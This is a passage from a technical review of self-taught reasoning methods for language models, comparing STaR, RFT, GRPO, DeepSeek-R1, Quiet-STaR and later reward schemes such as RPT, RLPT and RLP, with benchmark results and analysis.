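RFT lost to GRPO by 10.9 points, even though its settings were tuned with 27 trial runs across three problem sets and GRPO's with none. Three rounds of RFT recovered 3.2 of those points, not much more than the 2.3 points by which a score could change when Chaudhry re-tested the same model on a different machine. The rest of the gap could come from learning from failures, 300 rounds of fresh sampling instead of three, a higher learning rate or GRPO's larger number of samples. More samples can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO also led by 8 to 9 points on two other problem sets where both methods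 used the same number.

This result comes from only one synthetic task, one model and three random seeds. RFT also kept every correct sample, so its training data came mostly from easy problems. On another problem set, for example, about a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training examples. STaR wouldn't have had this disadvantage, because it keeps at most one rationale per question in each round.

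The two studies don't really conflict, because RAFT sampled from the improving model at every iteration and had hundreds of thousands of problems, whereas Chaudhry's RFT sampled once or three times and had at most 100 problems. Filtering seems able to come close to GRPO if the samples come from a recent enough version of the model. STaR could take thousands of training steps between rounds of sampling, so its samples could come from a much older version.

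GRPO still depends on a meaningful check of the answers, as STaR does. Goodman said plain STaR collapsed into gibberish on true-or-false logic problems, where half of all guesses pass. When Chaudhry assigned GRPO's rewards by coin flip, the model's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%, so learning from failures does not protect a model when the reward is unrelated to the answer.

### Whether training widens what a model can solve

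A model can improve by solving new problems or by solving the same problems more reliably. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, helps distinguish the two. If training only improves reliability, pass@1 will rise but pass@k at large k will not.

In Chaudhry's results, GRPO seems to have made the model more reliable. It raised the success rate of a single random attempt from 42.5% to 76.3%, but pass@64 did not rise. The starting rate was low partly because of formatting problems. A GRPO run that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, raised it to 60.3%, although greedy accuracy fell slightly. Chaudhry notes that his result agrees with Yue and colleagues (2025), who argued that RLVR sharpens what the original model can already do instead of adding to it.

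However, his test provides almost no evidence about whether GRPO can add new abilities. He measured pass@64 on 100 problems, and the untrained model had already solved 98 of them, so GRPO could have shown a new ability on only two. The result is still good evidence that GRPO improves reliability.

Training only on successes may narrow what a model can solve. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates RLVR into rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones. According to Chaudhry's summary, rewarding correct answers alone improved the score when the model had one attempt at a problem but lowered it when the model had many, while penalizing wrong answers alone often matched the full method. This fits the loss of variety that Xiong and colleagues saw, and it counts against STaR's filter, which doesn't penalize wrong answers.

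In STaR's addition experiment, GPT-J gradually learned to solve sums that it could almost never solve at first, even without hints. A method that learns only from its successes can still reach new problems if easier ones teach the skills they need. Testing the model only on problems it could already solve would not have revealed this.

### Was STaR a precursor of o1?

The case for a link between STaR and o1 rests partly on a Reuters story from July 2024, two months before o1 came out. *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* cites one unnamed source who saw similarities between the Strawberry project and STaR. An internal OpenAI document seen by Reuters described the project's purpose but not how it worked. Goodman told Reuters that STaR could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence, but he had no connection to OpenAI and wasn't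 familiar with Strawberry.

The story doesn't mention o1. *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, makes the connection by referring to "o1 (aka Strawberry)". Even if that is right, it only connects o1 to one person's impression of a similarity.

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1. Its announcement of the model, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes o1's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. OpenAI says this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working. The announcement doesn't specify the algorithm or the reward, and it doesn't mention STaR. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons.

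Outsiders have tried to work out how o1 works. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers four hypotheses. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) argues from o1's outputs that the model searches through possible solutions within its chain of thought, and proposes a version of STaR that would train a model on such searches. This is a reasonable guess about what o1 does, but it can't show how OpenAI trained the model.

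In his October 2024 talk, Goodman called STaR the "simplest kind of reinforcement learning to think with chain of thought". Asked whether the skill carries over to new tasks, he joked that he had friends in San Francisco with millions of GPUs, said they had tried this and it did seem to generalize, and pointed to o1. This is only a hint, because Goodman co-wrote STaR and didn't say exactly what his friends had tried, though he may well have had inside information by then.

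DeepSeek-R1 is easier to compare with STaR because DeepSeek published its training method. The company first trained R1-Zero with GRPO alone, rewarding correct final answers and a required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. As in STaR, the model wrote its own reasoning, and nothing checked the steps. But R1-Zero needed no worked examples or hints, tried each question 16 times and learned from its failures.

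R1 itself went through more stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on thousands of readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, sampled from the result, kept the good outputs and fine-tuned on those, then finished with more reinforcement learning. The sampling and filtering stage is the closest to STaR, though it comes after reinforcement learning has already produced much of the improvement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts the dataset from this stage at about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems.

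Despite this resemblance, OpenAI and DeepSeek could have arrived at similar methods without STaR, because rewarding outputs that succeed is the basis of REINFORCE, and training on a model's own best attempts goes back at least to expert iteration. There is a documented link for RLVR in general, since *Tulu 3* describes it as a simplified form of earlier methods for bootstrapping reasoning and cites both STaR and Quiet-STaR. But *Tulu 3* appeared two months after o1, so it isn't evidence of where OpenAI got its ideas.

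## Can a model learn to reason from ordinary text, as Quiet-STaR proposed?

A model can learn to reason from ordinary text to some extent. Quiet-STaR made a 7-billion-parameter model modestly better at questions it had never trained on, and methods from 2025 got larger gains from the same basic idea. But most of these newer methods relied on a model that could already reason or on text full of worked problems, and much of their lead disappeared once all the models went through ordinary reinforcement learning.

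### A reward that needs no known answers

People have to collect the questions and answers that STaR needs, and any collection covers only some kinds of reasoning. Ordinary text often leaves out the reasoning behind it, such as the steps a mathematician skips in a proof. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to reason from such text instead. A model that fills in the missing steps should predict the next line of the proof better.

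Quiet-STaR therefore replaces the answer filter with a test of prediction. The model generates a short hidden text, called a thought, after every token in a passage of web text. If a thought makes the text that actually follows more probable, training makes similar thoughts more likely.

Generating a thought before predicting text can help a real language model because the thought breaks a hard prediction into smaller steps. A perfect model would gain nothing from this, because it would already give every continuation the right probability.

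### Think, talk, learn

In the **think** step, Quiet-STaR generates a separate thought after every token in a passage. Writing these thoughts one at a time would be far too slow, so it generates them in parallel. A single pass through a language model produces a prediction at every position. Given "the cat sat", the model might sample "orange" after "the", "saw" after "cat" and "down" after "sat", and each of these words can begin its own thought. An attention mask keeps the thoughts separate by limiting each thought token to the text before the thought and the earlier tokens within it. Each further pass adds one token to every thought, so 16-token thoughts take about 16 passes however long the passage is.

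Two special tokens mark the start and end of each thought, and the model learns how to use them during training. Both start out with the model's internal representation of a dash, which often marks a pause in ordinary text.

**Talk.** At first the thoughts make predictions worse, because the model has not been trained on text interrupted in this way. Zelikman and colleagues added a small network, the mixing head, that uses the model's internal state before and after the thought to set the thought's weight. The final prediction is a weighted mix of the predictions with and without the thought.

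A thought can capture the meaning of the upcoming text and still miss the exact next word, so Quiet-STaR scores each thought on several of the tokens that follow. Scoring more than one token added 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.3 on GSM8K, but scoring more than two didn't help further.

The model writes several thoughts at each position. If p is the probability of the real continuation after one thought, and p̄ is the average of that probability over all the thoughts there, the reward is

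r = log p − log p̄

Suppose the model gives the actual continuation a probability of 0.4 after one thought and 0.1 after another. The average is 0.25, so the rewards are log(0.4/0.25) = +0.47 and log(0.1/0.25) = −0.92. REINFORCE would make the first thought more likely and the second less likely. Zelikman and colleagues dropped the negative rewards because training was more stable without them, although this may bias the result. Quiet-STaR therefore reinforces only thoughts that do better than average, much as STaR trains only on reasoning that led to correct answers.

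This reward compares thoughts with each other, not with having no thought. If the model would have given the continuation a probability of 0.5 without thinking, the better thought still earns +0.47 even though it makes the prediction worse. The mixing head can limit the damage by giving such thoughts little weight. Zelikman and colleagues also tried comparing thoughts directly with no thought, which scored about 0.5 points lower on GSM8K and about 3 points lower on CommonsenseQA.

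### Results on Mistral 7B

Zelikman and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model, and trained it further on either OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, or C4, a more general web collection. They tested it without worked examples. The model could use hidden thoughts, but it had to answer immediately, without written working.

| Quiet-STaR training text | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
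|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| C4 | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| OpenWebMath | 10.9% | 47.2% |

Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Quiet-STaR's scores are low (STaR reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA with an older model), but unlike STaR, Quiet-STaR didn't train on CommonsenseQA questions. The scores also seem to measure the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so part of the rise could be greater confidence in answers it already favoured.

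Another group has reproduced the result. In *Fast Quiet-STaR*, Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) re-ran the method on Mistral 7B, and its score rose from 4.9% to 9.8% on GSM8K and from 35.4% to 45.3% on CommonsenseQA. They trained for only 100 steps on about 200,000 tokens of text, so the training probably brought out abilities the model already had.

A model can also use hidden thoughts while writing out its reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had the model write eight solutions to each GSM8K problem and took the most common answer. With hidden thoughts, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 47.7%, but the test used only 128 problems, so the difference is about nine problems.

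The model may simply benefit from extra computation, whatever the thoughts contain. Goyal and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2023 with "pause" tokens, which let a model compute for longer without writing words. Fine-tuning with pauses raised CommonsenseQA accuracy only from 26.9% to 28.8% and lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that thoughts made of words help more. This is plausible, but the comparison is loose, because Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned on the tasks themselves and started from a lower score.

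### Where Quiet-STaR fell short

Thoughts made almost no difference to the model's predictions of most tokens. The benefit came from a small share of hard ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In a passage about making magnesium nitride, the model generated a thought about the reaction between magnesium and nitrogen, which made it easier to predict that the next words would be about heating the metal. Other helpful thoughts involved hardly any reasoning. Before the words "trickiest for students", the thought was "to be the more difficult", a rough version of the text that followed.

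In several runs, accuracy on the test questions rose and then fell as training continued. Zelikman and colleagues suspected that the thoughts gradually came to serve a different purpose, because nothing in the training kept them useful for answering questions.

The training was also unstable, because a thought's reward depends on how the model uses it, and the model is still learning how to use thoughts. Even a perfect thought gets no reward if the mixing head gives it no weight. But when the researchers removed the mixing head and relied only on the predictions after thoughts, the model quickly learned to ignore the thoughts, and its scores on the test questions didn't improve.

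Quiet-STaR also makes generation slower. Huang and colleagues found that Mistral 7B normally took 3.2 seconds to write 128 tokens after a 256-token prompt, but 52.7 seconds with 16-token thoughts. Quiet-STaR can't save time by skipping useless thoughts, because the mixing head sets a thought's weight only after the model has written it.

### Removing the thoughts again

Fast Quiet-STaR is meant to keep the benefit of thoughts without the model having to generate them. Huang and colleagues first trained the model with 16-token thoughts, then shortened them to 12 tokens and later to 8. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train a version that writes no thoughts, with the thinking model's predictions as a reference.

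| Average over four tests | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.0% | 48.7% |
| Quiet-STaR, 16-token thoughts | 39.2% | 57.5% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, 8-token thoughts | 41.7% | 53.5% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, no thoughts | 41.0% | 54.4% |

The version without thoughts is as fast as the original model. On Mistral it beat full Quiet-STaR, while on Qwen it kept about two-thirds of the gain.

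So a good part of the benefit doesn't require thinking before each token at test time. It could come from reasoning the model has absorbed, as Huang and colleagues believe, or from more training on mathematical text. Their main comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't include a model given ordinary training on the same text. Fast Quiet-STaR also trained for longer than Quiet-STaR. *LoopRPT* (2026) moves further from written thoughts by applying reinforcement learning to looped models, which reason in their hidden states.

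### Rewarding the right token or sentence

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, kept the thoughts but made them much longer. In their method, Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), a model reasons before predicting the next token. It receives a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the real text exactly and 0 otherwise, and training uses GRPO to compare eight attempts at each position. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) interprets ordinary next-token training as a kind of policy gradient. On that view, RPT mainly adds the reasoning before the prediction.

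RPT improved prediction. On the hardest tokens in a set of maths problems and solutions, the original model was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly and 1.4% when it reasoned first. After RPT, it was right 23.8% of the time when it reasoned first. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

But this is weak evidence that ordinary text can teach reasoning. The starting model had 14 billion parameters and had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training text was 4,428 competition maths problems with solutions, and Dong and colleagues used a smaller model to select the tokens that were hard to predict.

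The exact-match reward also gives no credit for reasonable alternatives. If the text reads "Electric force grows with charge size", a model that predicts "magnitude" instead of "size" earns nothing. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) makes this a general objection to reinforcement learning on raw text. Unlike a maths problem with a definite answer, a passage usually has many reasonable continuations, so matching the real one is only a proxy for good reasoning.

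*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this problem. Its method, RLPT, has the model predict a whole sentence, and a second model judges whether the prediction means the same as the real text. In some exercises the model also sees the sentence after the gap. At first, the judge rejected correct predictions if they covered several sentences. Results improved after it was changed to accept any prediction that matched the beginning of the real continuation.

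The training data consisted of web text, including Wikipedia and academic papers, and selected maths questions and answers. The models had already been fine-tuned on instructions, and the reported gains are in addition to any from that step. Qwen3-4B rose from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 20.6% to 27.2% on AIME 2024. Llama 3.2 3B had one of the largest gains, from 16.7% to 28.3% on GPQA-Diamond, but its final score was only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

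### Rewarding a better prediction

RLP, from NVIDIA, is closest to Quiet-STaR. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a thought according to how much it raises the probability of the next token:

r = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without generating thoughts. A thought that raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of +0.69, and one that lowers it to 0.1 gets −0.69. No second model has to judge the text, and a thought can be rewarded even if the right token is still not the most likely one.

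The comparison with no thought does not change how RLP updates the model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues sample several thoughts at each position, subtract the average reward from each thought's reward, and train on the difference. The score without a thought is the same for every thought at that position, so it cancels. If that score were 0.5 instead of 0.2, both rewards would be negative, but the update would be the same. The score is useful for measuring whether thinking helps, but in practice RLP ranks thoughts against each other, as Quiet-STaR does. Unlike Quiet-STaR, RLP also learns from the worse thoughts.

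In RLP, the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, for only one randomly chosen token per document. In one set of runs, training with the 2,048-token limit raised the model's average score from 34.0% to 42.2%. Training with a 64-token limit lowered it to 11.5%, probably because the model also learned to cut its written solutions short.

After RLP on a billion tokens of general training text, Qwen3-1.7B's average over maths and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, the relative gain of 19% that the paper headlines. Ordinary training on the same text raised the average to 30.9%. On GSM8K, ordinary training did almost as well as RLP (72.9% against 74.5%). RLP's advantage was mostly in science and general knowledge. On MMLU, for example, ordinary training lowered the score from 50.1% to 42.0%, while RLP raised it to 56.1%.

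RLP uses far more computation per token of text than ordinary training, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared the two methods using roughly equal total computation. They used 170 million tokens from a reasoning dataset for RLP and 6 billion for ordinary training. RLP still scored higher, at 43.4% compared with 38.0%.

The best evidence for Quiet-STaR's original idea comes from running RLP on different kinds of text. Training on 170 million tokens of academic papers raised the model's score from 34.2% to 41.7%, and the same amount of text from maths textbooks raised it to 41.6%. These scores are not far below the one it reached with as many tokens from the reasoning dataset. So the text apparently doesn't have to consist of questions with answers, although papers and textbooks contain more reasoning than most writing.

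Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with RPT on Qwen3-1.7B. RLP scored 43.4% to RPT's 41.7% when both used the same amount of text, and 42.9% to 35.7% when both used about the same computation. This was a hard setting for RPT, which Dong and colleagues had tested on a much larger model that could already reason.

### How much survives later training

Developers normally put a model through reinforcement learning on checkable problems anyway, so the practical question is whether training on text still helps after that. The table shows the text-trained models' lead in points over the comparison models, before and after both got the same further training.

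| Method | Starting model | Test | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | 14B reasoning model | 200 held-out questions | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| RLPT | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| RLPT | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| RLP | Qwen3-1.7B | Maths and science average | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| RLP | Nemotron 12B | Maths and science average | 18.5 | 2.8 |

RPT kept its lead, but the further training used only 256 questions and improved both models by 2 points or less. In the other cases the lead shrank by about 40% to 85%. The 12-billion-parameter model gained the most, going from 42.8% to 61.3%, but further training alone took the original model to 65.3%. The later training would probably have taught it much of what it learned from RLP.

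A larger lead remained in an experiment at Meta, but there the model learned from a stronger one. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a 120-billion-parameter model insert thoughts into ordinary text and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the result. They then used reinforcement learning to improve Llama's own thoughts, with the larger model judging whether Llama's continuations matched the real text. After further reinforcement learning on maths problems, Llama averaged 37.9% on five reasoning tests, compared with 12.0% when it went straight to the maths problems. It also scored more than twice as high as a version trained on the raw text. Thoughts in ordinary text can therefore greatly help a model that reasons poorly, at least if a stronger model writes the first ones.

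Adding thoughts to the text may also be unnecessary. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests first finding out how early in a model's training ordinary reinforcement learning starts to help. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further by training a model to predict raw text in the usual way, without thoughts, while also training it on its own correct solutions to checkable problems. Wrong solutions get a weight of zero, as in STaR, and correct ones get more weight when the model rarely succeeds.

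Song and colleagues tested this on reasoning puzzles with a 124-million-parameter model trained from scratch. Mixing the two gave higher accuracy than doing them in sequence with the same total computation. The model is tiny, the puzzles are artificial, and they compared the method with conventional training, not RLP. But the result shows that reinforcement learning can start earlier without requiring the model to reason about every kind of text.
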